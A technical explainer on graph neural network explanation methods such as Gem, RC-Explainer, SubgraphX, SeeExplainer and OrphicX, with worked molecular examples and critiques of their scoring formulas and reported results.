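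The target GNN in the Gem experiments misclassified about one molecule in nine in the mutagenicity data and about one in five (21.4%) in NCI1, a set of compounds screened for activity against cancer cells. The share of affected scores may be lower, because Gem calculates the scores on the target GNN's training graphs, where networks usually make fewer mistakes.

Scores against the true label are useful for debugging, since an edge with a strongly negative score in a misclassified molecule is a likely source of the error. To explain the prediction itself, an explainer can replace $y$ with $\hat{y}$ in Gem's formula, which also removes the need for labels.

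### Why the information gain is not a full mutual information

Mutual information describes two quantities that vary. To calculate how much a graph $G$ reveals about a class $Y$, we need the conditional entropy averaged over all the graphs that might occur:

$$H(Y \mid G) = -\sum_{g} P(g) \sum_{c} p(c \mid g)\,\ln p(c \mid g)$$

Conditional entropy sums over both graphs and classes. RC-Explainer's conditional term, $-p(\hat{y} \mid G)\ln p(\hat{y} \mid G_s)$, omits both sums because it concerns one reduced graph and one class. Strictly, a graph fixed in advance has zero mutual information with anything, since observing it cannot reduce uncertainty.

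The term belongs to a different quantity, the cross-entropy between the network's output on the full graph and its output on the reduced one:

$$-\sum_{c} p(c \mid G)\,\ln p(c \mid G_s)$$

Wang and colleagues keep only the term for the predicted class. The weight from the full graph matters because an entropy would use the reduced graph's probability $p$ both as the weight and inside the logarithm, giving $-p \ln p$. That expression rises with $p$ until $p$ reaches about 0.37. The carbon–carbon bond, which raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.35, would then score slightly below zero even though it makes the predicted class more likely.

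Because RC-Explainer's score omits the other classes, it favours evidence for the predicted class over a faithful copy of the network's original confidence. Suppose the full molecule has a mutagenic probability of 0.90, and adding the second nitrogen–oxygen bond again raises the subgraph's probability from 0.72 to 0.95. RC-Explainer's score is $0.9 \ln(0.95/0.72) = 0.249$. The omitted term for "non-mutagenic" is $0.1 \ln(0.05/0.28) = -0.172$, so the full cross-entropy improves by only 0.077. The full cross-entropy is best when the subgraph reproduces the original 0.90, which 0.95 overshoots, while RC-Explainer's version keeps improving until the probability reaches 1.

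The score also behaves differently from mutual information as the subgraph grows. Adding an edge can give a negative information-gain score, whereas observing more variables can never reduce the mutual information with $Y$.

The objective can be closer to the textbook definition of mutual information if the subgraph is random. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses GNNExplainer this way. Each edge is present with its own probability, and the conditional entropy is an average over subgraphs drawn from those probabilities. Ying and colleagues avoid the repeated draws by running the network once on the average graph, which is why their edge weights are fractional. Lin and colleagues also present Gem as an approximate way to maximise mutual information, but they score each edge by the difference in loss.

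### Averaging over the surrounding edges

Both scores depend on which other edges are present. The following outputs for nitromethane extend the earlier example and show how much those edges can change the scores.

| Bonds in the input | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen | 0.30 |
| Carbon–nitrogen | 0.30 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen and carbon–nitrogen | 0.40 |
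| Both nitrogen–oxygen | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.90 |

A nitrogen–oxygen bond adds 0.10 when the graph is empty or contains only the carbon–nitrogen bond, 0.55 when it contains only the other nitrogen–oxygen bond, and 0.50 when it contains both. Gem's comparison would give this bond 0.50, while RC-Explainer's first step would give it 0.10, the same as the carbon–nitrogen bond.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, averages over all these settings. Imagine adding the bonds in a random order and crediting each with the change in output when it arrives. A bond's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

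$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ bonds, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the bonds in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the bonds in $S$ come before bond $i$. For a nitrogen–oxygen bond in nitromethane, the empty set and the set of both other bonds each get a weight of 1/3, and the two one-bond sets get 1/6 each. Each nitrogen–oxygen bond has a value of 0.308, and the carbon–nitrogen bond has a value of 0.083. The three values sum to 0.70, the full rise in output from 0.20 with no bonds to 0.90 with all three.

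The cost is the number of settings. In a molecule with 31 bonds, each bond has about a billion of them.

### SubgraphX

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, calculate a Shapley value for a whole candidate subgraph. Their method, SubgraphX, treats the subgraph as one player and each remaining node as a separate player. If we do the same with bonds in the nitromethane example, the pair of nitrogen–oxygen bonds contributes 0.65 when added to the empty graph and 0.60 when added to the carbon–nitrogen bond, so its value is the average, 0.625.

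SubgraphX estimates this average by sampling:

1. Draw a random set of nodes, called a coalition, from those within $L$ edges of the subgraph, where $L$ is the number of layers in the network.
2. Run the network with the features of every node outside the coalition set to zero.
3. Restore the features of the subgraph's nodes, run the network again and record the change in the predicted probability.
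4. Repeat with new coalitions, 100 times in the experiments, and average the changes.

This average approximates the Shapley value only if the sampling follows the weights in the formula, for example by shuffling the players and taking those that come before the subgraph.

SubgraphX keeps every node and edge in place while it scores a candidate, and removes nodes only when it searches for new candidates. Yuan and colleagues chose this because graphs are very sensitive to changes in their structure. The restriction to nodes within $L$ edges relies on the limited reach of message passing. It is an approximation for whole-graph classification, because the readout also combines information from distant nodes, whose features are set to zero in every sample.

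To find good candidates, SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The root of the tree is the input graph. Each branch removes one node along with its edges, and if the graph falls apart, only the largest piece survives. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough. At each fork, the search takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

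$R(a)$ is the Shapley score of the subgraph that the action produces, $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier searches reached through it, and $C(a)$ is the number of times earlier searches have taken it. The fraction shrinks with each visit, so early searches explore and later ones concentrate on branches that have led to high scores. After 20 searches, SubgraphX reports the best final subgraph.

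Yuan and colleagues timed the method on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms.

| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all coalitions within $L$ edges | More than 10 hours | – |
| Tree search, 1,000 coalitions from the whole graph | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, 100 coalitions within $L$ edges | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

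Fidelity here is the drop in predicted probability after removing the explanation, so higher is better. PGExplainer trains one network to produce edge masks for many graphs. Yuan and colleagues attribute the elevenfold gain over whole-graph sampling to their approximation, but SubgraphX also drew a tenth as many samples, which could account for most of the gain. The smaller pool of nodes may be why 100 samples are enough.

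The SubgraphX experiments also included the same tree search with a simpler score, the network's output on the candidate alone. SubgraphX had higher fidelity than this version and the other baselines in five of six experiments. Fidelity of this kind tests necessity, so the comparison favours the Shapley score to some extent. The Shapley score averages over settings that include some where most of the nearby graph is present, while the simpler score tests only sufficiency.

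Later work mostly tried to make these averages faster to compute or better suited to graphs. Akkas (2024), in *GNNShap*, argued that earlier Shapley explainers for graphs drew too few samples and that some concentrated on very small and very large coalitions. GNNShap scores edges, samples coalitions of every size and runs them in batches on graphics processors, which made it faster than the baselines and gave it higher fidelity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *GStarX*, argued that the Shapley value suits graph networks poorly and replaced it with a value that takes the graph's structure into account. Wu, Hao and Fan (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities*, used another idea from game theory, the externality, in which a group's worth depends partly on how the players outside it are organised.

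### Thresholded Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value averages the same changes in output but gives every setting equal weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the nitromethane example, the Banzhaf value is 0.3125 for each nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.0875 for the carbon–nitrogen bond. These sum to 0.7125, slightly more than the 0.70 available, so Banzhaf values don't divide the output exactly. However, they tend to be more robust than Shapley values for explaining models, according to *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024).

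Chhablani, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, used them to find edges whose deletion changes a node's predicted class. Their $v(S)$ is the drop in the predicted class's probability when they delete the edges in $S$. They subtract a small threshold $B$ from each drop and set negative results to zero, so that small fluctuations don't add up to a spurious score.

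Equal weights also allow the explainer to reuse its samples. For each edge, it subtracts the average fall over the sampled sets without that edge from the average over the sets with it, so every run counts towards every edge's score. For a graph with $n$ edges, Chhablani and colleagues' method needs at most $\frac{128}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{5n}{\delta}$ runs to rank all clearly separated edges correctly with probability $1 - \delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap that counts as clear. Sampling for each edge separately needs at most $\frac{4n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, reuse lowers the bound by almost two-thirds for 100 edges, but gives no advantage for a typical molecule with 31.

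On an artificial tree with cycles attached, deleting the three edges with the highest Banzhaf values left the predicted class unchanged for 28% of nodes, compared with 38% for Shapley values (lower is better). Banzhaf values took 46 seconds to compute and Shapley values took 188. A threshold of 0.05 reduced the Banzhaf time to 40 seconds. On a tree with grids attached, Banzhaf values were also faster for three edges (224 seconds against 789) but slightly less effective. For five edges, the times were nearly equal. These runs sampled only sets with as many edges as the explanation, so they averaged over a small part of the settings in the formula.

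### Deleting whole substructures

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeeExplainer, a more recent method that avoids averaging by deleting groups of edges together. It divides a graph into connected groups of nodes, called granular balls, before it scores anything.

For a graph with $n$ nodes, SeeExplainer picks the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres. It assigns the other nodes to these centres by a breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the centres one edge at a time. Each centre and its assigned nodes form a ball. SeeExplainer then tries to split each ball in two around its two best-connected nodes. The quality of a ball is its number of edges divided by its number of nodes, and SeeExplainer keeps the split if the qualities of the two new balls add up to more than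 the quality of the original.

The three atoms of a nitro group have two bonds, so their quality is 2/3. Splitting off one oxygen gives qualities of 1/2 and 0, which add up to less than 2/3, so the group stays whole. A ring of six carbons has a quality of 1. Splitting it into two chains of three gives 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the ring breaks up, although chemists regard it as a unit. The splits don't depend on the target GNN, and bonds that the network uses together can end up in different balls.

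SeeExplainer next deletes each ball, and each edge between balls, from the full graph. The score is the fall in the network's output for the true label, so misclassified graphs cause the same problem as in Gem. The explanation consists of every ball and connecting edge that scores above the average for deleting a single edge of the original graph.

Chen and colleagues treat a ball score above this threshold as a sign of synergy, meaning that the ball's edges contribute more together than separately. But this compares several edges with one. A ball with three average edges and no interaction between them would score three times the threshold. A test for synergy would compare the ball's score with the sum of its edges' scores.

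Whether two edges score more together than separately depends on the reference graph. In the nitromethane table, adding both nitrogen–oxygen bonds to an empty graph raises the output by 0.65, while adding either alone raises it by 0.10. Deleting both from the full graph lowers the output by 0.60, less than the sum of the two single deletions, which lower it by 0.50 each. In deletion tests, a joint score above the sum of the single scores is typical of edges that can substitute for each other. Chen and colleagues describe a nitro group whose two bonds score more together than separately, and they interpret this as the bonds forming a functional unit. In a deletion test, it suggests instead that either bond can partly make up for the loss of the other.

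The SeeExplainer paper combines the two deletion tests into one measure of success: the fall in output when the explanation is deleted, minus the fall when everything else is deleted. The full graph's output cancels, so the measure equals the output on the explanation minus the output on the rest of the graph. SeeExplainer scored highest on all ten datasets with both a GIN and a GCN. On the mutagenicity data with a GIN, it scored 78.6%, against 55.6% for the next best method, and leaving the balls out of the explanation reduced its score to 47.1%. The paper did not compare SeeExplainer with Gem, RC-Explainer or SubgraphX.

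The comparison also doesn't control for the size of the explanations. Chen and colleagues averaged each method's results over five sparsity levels, which set how much of the graph an explanation leaves out. SeeExplainer's results were nearly identical at all five, because its threshold alone determines how much of the graph it keeps. Keeping more of the graph is an advantage on this measure, since a larger explanation usually preserves more of the output and leaves less of the graph behind.

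## How Gem prunes edges by model error and trains a network to predict the result

Gem first uses error-change scores to reduce each training graph to a small subgraph, a stage Lin and colleagues call distillation. It then trains another network to predict these subgraphs, so explaining a new graph requires no deletions.

### Granger causality for a subgraph

Like CXPlain, Gem uses Granger's definition of causality, under which an edge causes a prediction if the prediction gets worse without it. Lin and colleagues extend the definition from one edge to a compact subgraph. The computation graph contains everything that can affect the prediction, so it serves as Granger's "all available information". A subgraph counts as the cause if the network gives the same output on it as on the whole computation graph.

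The definition for an edge tests necessity, while the definition for a subgraph tests sufficiency. The two tests can disagree when edges substitute for each other. Distillation partly addresses this by measuring the error again after every deletion.

### Pruning one edge at a time

For a single graph, distillation works as follows:

1. Delete each edge on its own from the full graph and record its error-change score, the rise in the target GNN's loss.
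2. Sort the edges from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Delete the next edge in that order from whatever remains of the graph. If the explanation has to be connected, keep only the largest connected piece.
4. Run the target GNN again. If the error has risen, undo the deletion and record the change in error as the edge's weight. Otherwise, make the deletion permanent.
5. After trying every edge, trim the surviving graph to the $k$ most important edges.

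A graph with $n$ edges needs about $2n + 1$ runs of the network: one on the full graph, $n$ for the initial scores and $n$ for the pruning. For a molecule with 31 bonds, that is 63 runs.

The earlier example of a network that needs only one of two edges, $a$ and $b$, shows why the second round of runs matters. Suppose the graph also has an edge $c$ that hardly affects the output. The network gives the true class a probability of 0.90 if the input contains $c$ and at least one of $a$ and $b$, 0.89 if it contains $a$ or $b$ without $c$, and 0.10 if it contains neither $a$ nor $b$. In the full graph, $a$ and $b$ both score 0 and $c$ scores $\ln(0.90/0.89) = 0.011$. An explainer that picked the top-scoring edge would choose $c$, but with $c$ alone the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.10.

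Gem's pruning begins with the two edges that score 0, in either order.

| Deletion tried | Edges left | Error before | Error after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$, $c$ | 0.105 | 0.105 | $a$ stays out |
| $b$ | $c$ | 0.105 | 2.303 | $b$ goes back, with a rise of 2.197 |
| $c$ | $b$ | 0.105 | 0.117 | $c$ goes back, with a rise of 0.011 |

Once $a$ is deleted, $b$ has no substitute, so deleting $b$ causes a large rise in error. Trimming the graph to one edge should therefore leave $b$, and with that edge alone the network gives the true class 0.89. If $b$ had come first in the order, $a$ would have remained instead. The explanation contains one sufficient edge but doesn't show that another would have worked as well.

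Edge $c$ survives the pruning because Gem restores any edge whose removal raises the error, even slightly. The final trimming has to remove such edges. It does this without running the network again, using weights that Gem measured at different points in the pruning, when different edges were present.

Gem measures error against the true label. When the network misclassifies a graph, pruning therefore keeps every deletion that makes the true class more likely, which moves the network's output away from the prediction Gem is supposed to explain.

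### A sign error in the printed pseudocode

Lin and colleagues give pseudocode for the procedure in an appendix. It defines an edge's weight as the error before the edge's deletion minus the error after it, which is negative for every edge that survives. In the example, $b$ gets −2.197 and $c$ gets −0.011. The trimming step then sorts the survivors by weight in ascending order and deletes from the start of the list. Taken literally, this step removes the most important edges first, so it deletes $b$ before $c$. The loop also continues while at least $k$ edges remain, which would leave $k - 1$.

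These are probably mistakes in the write-up, not the method. Lin and colleagues describe the explanation in their conference slides as the top-K most important edges. The distilled subgraphs also did well in the experiments, which would be surprising if the best edges were missing. And the second stage could not learn negative weights, because its outputs lie between 0 and 1. The ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *ICML2021-Gem* (2021) lists the official code, last updated in April 2022. Anyone reimplementing Gem should check the trimming order in that code before relying on the pseudocode.

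### Predicting the weights with a graph auto-encoder

An auto-encoder compresses its input into a short numerical code and then reconstructs something from the code. Gem's version compresses a graph into one vector per node and produces a weight for each edge. Three GCN layers, with outputs of 32, 32 and 16 numbers, turn node $i$ into a vector $z_i$. The weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

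$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \sigma(z_i \cdot z_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If $z_i = (1, 2)$ and $z_j = (1, 0.5)$, for example, their dot product is 2, so the edge gets a weight of 0.88. If $z_j$ were $(-1, 0)$, the dot product would be −1 and the weight 0.27. The formula gives a value for every pair of nodes, but Gem uses only the pairs joined by an edge in the original graph.

Training minimises the squared difference between these weights and the distilled ones. A distilled weight can exceed 1 (the weight for $b$ is 2.197), so the training code would have to rescale the distilled weights first. Lin and colleagues do not describe this rescaling.

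For node classification, the auto-encoder also needs an input that identifies the target node, the one whose prediction it is explaining. Gem labels each node with its distance from the target: 0 for the target itself, 1 for its neighbours, and so on. It converts each label into a vector with a 1 in the corresponding place and 0s elsewhere, and uses that vector as the node's features. For a predicted link between two nodes, each label would hold the node's distances to both ends of the link.

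A molecule has no target node, so Gem labels its atoms with the Weisfeiler–Lehman algorithm instead. The algorithm repeatedly combines each atom's label with its neighbours' labels, so that atoms with the same structural role get the same label.

After training, Gem can explain a new graph in one pass through the auto-encoder, without using the true label or running the target GNN. PGExplainer's network, by contrast, takes node vectors from inside the target GNN as input.

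The disadvantage is that Gem doesn't check a new explanation against the network it is meant to explain. The auto-encoder also can't give interchangeable edges different weights. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a carbon ring with nitro groups at opposite ends, the two groups occupy equivalent positions, so the GCN layers give the matching atoms identical vectors and the matching bonds get identical weights. If one group is enough for the target GNN's prediction, distillation keeps one and deletes the other, but the auto-encoder can only give both an intermediate weight.

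### Experiments on artificial graphs and molecules

Lin and colleagues tested Gem in 2021 on two artificial graphs and two collections of molecules. BA-Shapes is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached, and a node's class is its position in a house (top, middle or bottom) or "none". Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with six-node cycles attached, and its classes are "cycle" and "none". Lin and colleagues report 80 cycles, but the graph's 871 nodes match 60 cycles and a tree of 511 nodes. The molecules came from the mutagenicity data, which they call Mutag, and from NCI1, the compounds screened against cancer cells.

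The test sets had 50 nodes from BA-Shapes, 45 from Tree-Cycles, 434 Mutag molecules and 410 from NCI1. For each node or molecule, the researchers fed the $K$ highest-ranked edges to the target GNN and checked the predicted class. On BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles they set $K$ near six, the number of edges in a house or a cycle. Mutag molecules average 30 edges, so $K = 15$ keeps half of a typical molecule and $K = 30$ often keeps all of it.

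The figures below are percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset and size | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, $K = 5$ | 93.4 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| BA-Shapes, $K = 9$ | 99.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Tree-Cycles, $K = 6$ | 86.1 | 14.3 | 94.4 |
| Tree-Cycles, $K = 8$ | 92.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Tree-Cycles, $K = 10$ | 95.4 | 96.1 | 89.4 |
| Mutag, $K = 15$ | 66.3 | 67.1 | – |
| Mutag, $K = 25$ | 82.1 | 75.8 | – |
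| NCI1, $K = 15$ | 56.9 | 59.3 | – |
| NCI1, $K = 20$ | 65.3 | 61.8 | – |
| NCI1, $K = 30$ | 72.8 | 72.0 | – |

Lin and colleagues conclude that Gem is consistently the most accurate overall. It came first in 13 of the 18 settings they tested on full test sets. PGExplainer beat it on Tree-Cycles at $K = 6$, where the explanation has exactly enough edges for one cycle. GNNExplainer did better on Tree-Cycles at $K = 10$, on Mutag at $K = 15$ and on NCI1 at $K = 15$ and $K = 25$. Gem therefore lost on both sets of molecules at the smallest explanation size, which is the hardest test. Its 56.9% on NCI1 is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

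The abstract reports an improvement of up to 30%, which the text attributes to the comparison with GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes at $K = 5$. But Gem's 93.4% is only 13% higher than GNNExplainer's 82.4%, while it is 30% higher than PGExplainer's 71.9%.

PGExplainer has no full Mutag results because its designers assumed that nitro and amino groups explain mutagenicity and trained it only on mutagenic molecules with at least one of these groups. On these molecules at $K = 15$, Gem scored 64.0%, GNNExplainer 60.0% and PGExplainer 22.5%. In two examples from Lin and colleagues, Gem's explanation contains both the carbon ring and the nitro group, while GNNExplainer's contains only one of the two, which was not enough for the target GNN to predict "mutagenic". PGExplainer found the nitro groups in both molecules, but the target GNN predicted a low probability of "mutagenic" from those groups alone.

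### Accuracy lost in the second stage

On Mutag at $K = 15$, Lin and colleagues report that the distilled subgraphs kept the prediction in 90.7% of cases and the auto-encoder's explanations in 66.3%. On NCI1, the figures were 82.0% and 56.9%. The gap narrows for larger explanations. At $K = 30$ on Mutag, the figures were 95.8% and 83.4%.

The 90.7% comes from training molecules, where distillation could use the true label and run the target GNN on each reduced graph, while the 66.3% comes from the 434 test molecules, which the auto-encoder had never seen. Some of the gap may come from the difference in molecules, and some from the auto-encoder's failure to reproduce the distilled weights. Running distillation on the test molecules would separate the two, but Lin and colleagues did not report that comparison.

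What the second stage provides is speed. These are the times to explain one instance, in milliseconds, as Lin and colleagues measured them:

| Dataset | Gem | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.5 | 6.7 | 265.2 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.5 | 6.5 | 204.5 |
| Mutag | 0.05 | 5.5 | 257.6 |
| NCI1 | 0.02 | – | 259.8 |

The speed-up of 110 times in the paper's abstract is relative to PGExplainer on Mutag. Gem is about 5,000 times as fast as GNNExplainer on the same data.

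These times exclude preparation. Distilling 1,000 Mutag molecules took 90 seconds, and training the auto-encoder on about as many took less than 6 seconds. GNNExplainer could explain roughly 370 molecules in that time, so Gem is faster overall only when there are more molecules than that to explain.

Distillation took about 90 milliseconds per molecule, a third of GNNExplainer's time. Lin and colleagues point out that it can explain a graph directly if the true label is available, and scoring against the predicted class instead would remove the need for that label. The auto-encoder is therefore hard to justify for a few hundred molecules, because it saves less than a tenth of a second on each one and its explanations may be much less accurate.

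### OrphicX

In *OrphicX*, the 2022 successor to Gem, Lin and colleagues criticise their earlier method for treating edges as independent. OrphicX uses an auto-encoder instead of scoring edges by deletion. The auto-encoder gives each node a vector of 16 numbers, of which three are "causal" factors that should determine the prediction and 13 are "spurious" factors that should not. It must reconstruct the graph from all 16, but the explanation comes from only the three causal factors.

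To find out how much the causal factors affect the prediction, OrphicX has to separate their influence from that of the node features. In a molecule, the elements present influence both the pattern of bonds and the network's output, so they could create a misleading association between the two. The standard remedy is the backdoor adjustment:

$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\,P(X)$$

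OrphicX holds the causal factors $Z_c$ fixed, combines them with node features $X$ and spurious factors from randomly chosen graphs, and averages the target GNN's outputs. This can pair one molecule's bonds with another molecule's atoms, so the GNN's input graphs may be chemically unrealistic.

OrphicX repeats this for $N$ settings of the causal factors. If $p_i$ is the average output for setting $i$, the score, called the information flow, is

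$$I(Z_c \to y) = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Suppose there are two settings, one giving "mutagenic" 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average output is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693, and each separate output has an entropy of 0.325. The information flow is the difference, 0.368 nats. If both settings gave 0.9, it would be zero, because changing the factors would make no difference. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues used 25 settings with 1,000 combinations each, so one estimate takes 25,000 runs of the target GNN.

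Training maximises the information flow. Three other loss terms favour a small explanation, a realistic reconstruction, and a match between the target GNN's output on the explanation and its output on the full graph. OrphicX needs no true labels, but unlike Gem it needs gradients from the target GNN.

Adding random noise to the factors gave some evidence that the separation works. With the strongest noise on the causal factors, the target GNN's accuracy on Mutag fell from 93.5% to 82.6%. The same noise on the spurious factors reduced it only to 92.6%.

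Using half of each molecule's edges, OrphicX's explanations kept the prediction for 71.4% of Mutag molecules and 66.9% of NCI1 molecules, compared with 66.4% and 61.8% for Gem. On BA-Shapes at $K = 5$, OrphicX scored 82.4%, while Gem scored 64.7%, well below the 93.4% reported in Gem's own paper.

Lin and colleagues also used the area under the curve (AUC) to check whether each method ranked the edges of the planted patterns above the others. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern edge gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge from elsewhere, so a random ranking scores 0.5. On BA-Shapes, Gem scored 0.597, GNNExplainer 0.956 and OrphicX 0.988. Lin and colleagues suspect that Gem's distillation breaks up the patterns. That would fit the pruning rule, which deletes any edge of a house that the network doesn't need for its prediction, even if the remaining edges no longer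 form a house.

The evidence for OrphicX's causal claims is weaker. To test OrphicX on a change in node features, Lin and colleagues divided the Mutag molecules into two clusters by their features, trained it on one and tested it on the other. With 70% of the edges, accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 77.2% in the ordinary test. They call the method robust to the change, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of ten points. On NCI1 with 90% of the edges, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.4% to 87.3%.

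They also retrained OrphicX without each of the three additional loss terms. In the worst case, accuracy on Mutag fell from 85.4% to 59.4%. For the information-flow term, they show only that removing it spreads the causal influence across all 16 factors, so the accuracy results can't be used to determine how much of OrphicX's advantage comes from its causal score.

### ACGAN-GNNExplainer

In *ACGAN-GNNExplainer*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) follow Gem in using deletion scores as training targets. They delete one edge at a time, record the change in the target GNN's predicted probability, and rank the edges by that change. They call the top-ranked edges the "real" explanation.

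The method then trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a graph and its predicted class and produces a weight for each edge. The discriminator learns to distinguish "real" explanations from generated ones and to predict the class of each. The generator learns to produce explanations that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the right class.

This procedure leaves out Gem's pruning, so edges that can replace each other bring back the original problem. In the three-edge example, $a$ and $b$ score 0 and $c$ scores 0.01. If the explanation can have only one edge, the "real" explanation would be $c$, the edge that matters least.

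Li and colleagues found that explanations from the two networks alone were not faithful enough to the target GNN. They therefore added a penalty to the generator's loss equal to the squared difference between the target GNN's outputs on the full graph and on the explanation. In the example, the penalty would be large for $c$, which gives 0.10 where the full graph gives 0.90. Because the penalty is computed on the whole explanation, it can correct for some of what single deletions miss.

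The results were mixed. On BA-Shapes at $K = 5$, Gem's explanations kept the prediction for 94.1% of nodes, compared with 79.4% for the new method. The new method did better on molecules, scoring 65.7% on NCI1 with half of the edges, compared with 56.4% for Gem. *Reliable and faithful generative explainers* (2024), a follow-up with a second explainer of the same type, attributes Gem's uneven precision across tasks to the way it generates explanations. But on the mutagenicity data with half of the edges, the new method tied with GNNExplainer at 61.8%, even though GNNExplainer needs no training targets.

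## How RC-Explainer and CastX choose edges one at a time

Gem measures its scores once, on the full graph, and uses them to set the order of its deletions. RC-Explainer and CastX instead consider their earlier choices each time they pick an edge. RC-Explainer adds edges, starting from none, while CastX removes them from the full graph. Both methods replace a search through every possible subgraph, which is feasible only when the graph or the explanation is small.

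### The number of possible subgraphs

If an explanation may contain $K$ of a graph's $n$ edges, the number of candidates is

$$\binom{n}{K} = \frac{n!}{K!\,(n-K)!}$$

A molecule with 31 bonds has 31,465 subgraphs of four bonds, which is few enough to test them all, but it has about 300 million subgraphs of 15 bonds. One dataset in the RC-Explainer experiments consists of social networks with an average of 595 edges. A network of that size has about $10^{83}$ subgraphs containing a tenth of its edges.

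Finding the best subgraph is NP-hard in general, as Wang and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. (They call the number of candidates super-exponential in the number of edges, but a graph with $n$ edges has only $2^n$ sets of edges.) They add that a score for a whole subgraph doesn't show how much each edge contributes. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) also treats the task as combinatorial optimisation, and criticises earlier methods for relaxing the problem to continuous values or relying on hand-crafted search rules.

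### Causal screening

Causal screening, which dates from 2020–21, builds the explanation greedily:

1. Start with no edges.
2. Add each remaining edge in turn to the edges already chosen, run the target GNN and calculate the new edge's information-gain score.
3. Keep the edge with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the explanation has $K$ edges.

In the nitromethane example, the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.20 with no bonds and 0.30 with any single bond, so all three bonds tie at the first step with a gain of $0.9\ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.365$. If the search picks a nitrogen–oxygen bond first, adding the other nitrogen–oxygen bond raises the probability to 0.85, a gain of 0.937, while adding the carbon–nitrogen bond would gain only 0.259, so the search ends with the right pair. If it picks the carbon–nitrogen bond first, the highest probability it can reach with two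 bonds is 0.40.

To choose $K$ of $n$ edges, the search runs the network $n$ times for the first edge, $n-1$ times for the second and so on, for a total of $K(2n-K+1)/2$ runs. (Wang and colleagues print $2(n-K) \times K/2$, which would be zero for $K = n$, so they probably misplaced a bracket.) Choosing four of 31 bonds takes 118 runs, and ranking all 31 takes 496, compared with 63 for Gem's distillation. Choosing 60 of 595 edges takes 33,930.

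A greedy search works badly when edges matter only in combination. Suppose a network needs both edges $a$ and $b$ to predict "mutagenic", and a third edge, $c$, makes very little difference.

| Edges in the input | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|
| None, $a$ only, or $b$ only | 0.10 |
| $c$ only, or $c$ with one of $a$ and $b$ | 0.11 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.91 |

At the first step, adding $a$ or $b$ alone gains nothing, so the search takes $c$. Adding either one at the second step still gains nothing, because neither works without the other. A two-edge explanation therefore consists of $c$ and one of the two edges that matter, and the network's output for it is 0.11. A third step would complete the pair, but a large graph can contain dozens of edges like $c$, and the search would add them all first.

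Beam search, a standard remedy, keeps several partial subgraphs at each step instead of one. If it kept two, the search above would retain $a$ or $b$ alongside $c$ and find the pair at the next step. The appendix to the RC-Explainer paper lists beam sizes from 2 to 16 among its settings, but the main text doesn't describe how RC-Explainer uses them.

### Screening as reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues objected that running the greedy search on every graph is slow when the graphs are large and learns nothing from one graph that could help with the next. In RC-Explainer, they replaced it with reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding actions that turn out well.

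The agent's state is the set of edges it has chosen so far, $G_{k-1}$. Its possible actions are the remaining edges, and taking an action adds that edge to the set. The reward for adding $e_k$ is the information-gain score plus or minus 1:

$$R(G_{k-1}, e_k) = A(e_k \mid G_{k-1}) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(G_{k-1} \cup \{e_k\}) = \hat{y} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In nitromethane, the reward for adding one nitrogen–oxygen bond to the empty graph is $0.365 - 1 = -0.635$, with 1 subtracted because the network still predicts "non-mutagenic". Adding the other nitrogen–oxygen bond changes the prediction to "mutagenic", so the reward is $0.937 + 1 = 1.937$. The reward for then adding the carbon–nitrogen bond is $0.051 + 1 = 1.051$, mostly because the network already predicts the right class.

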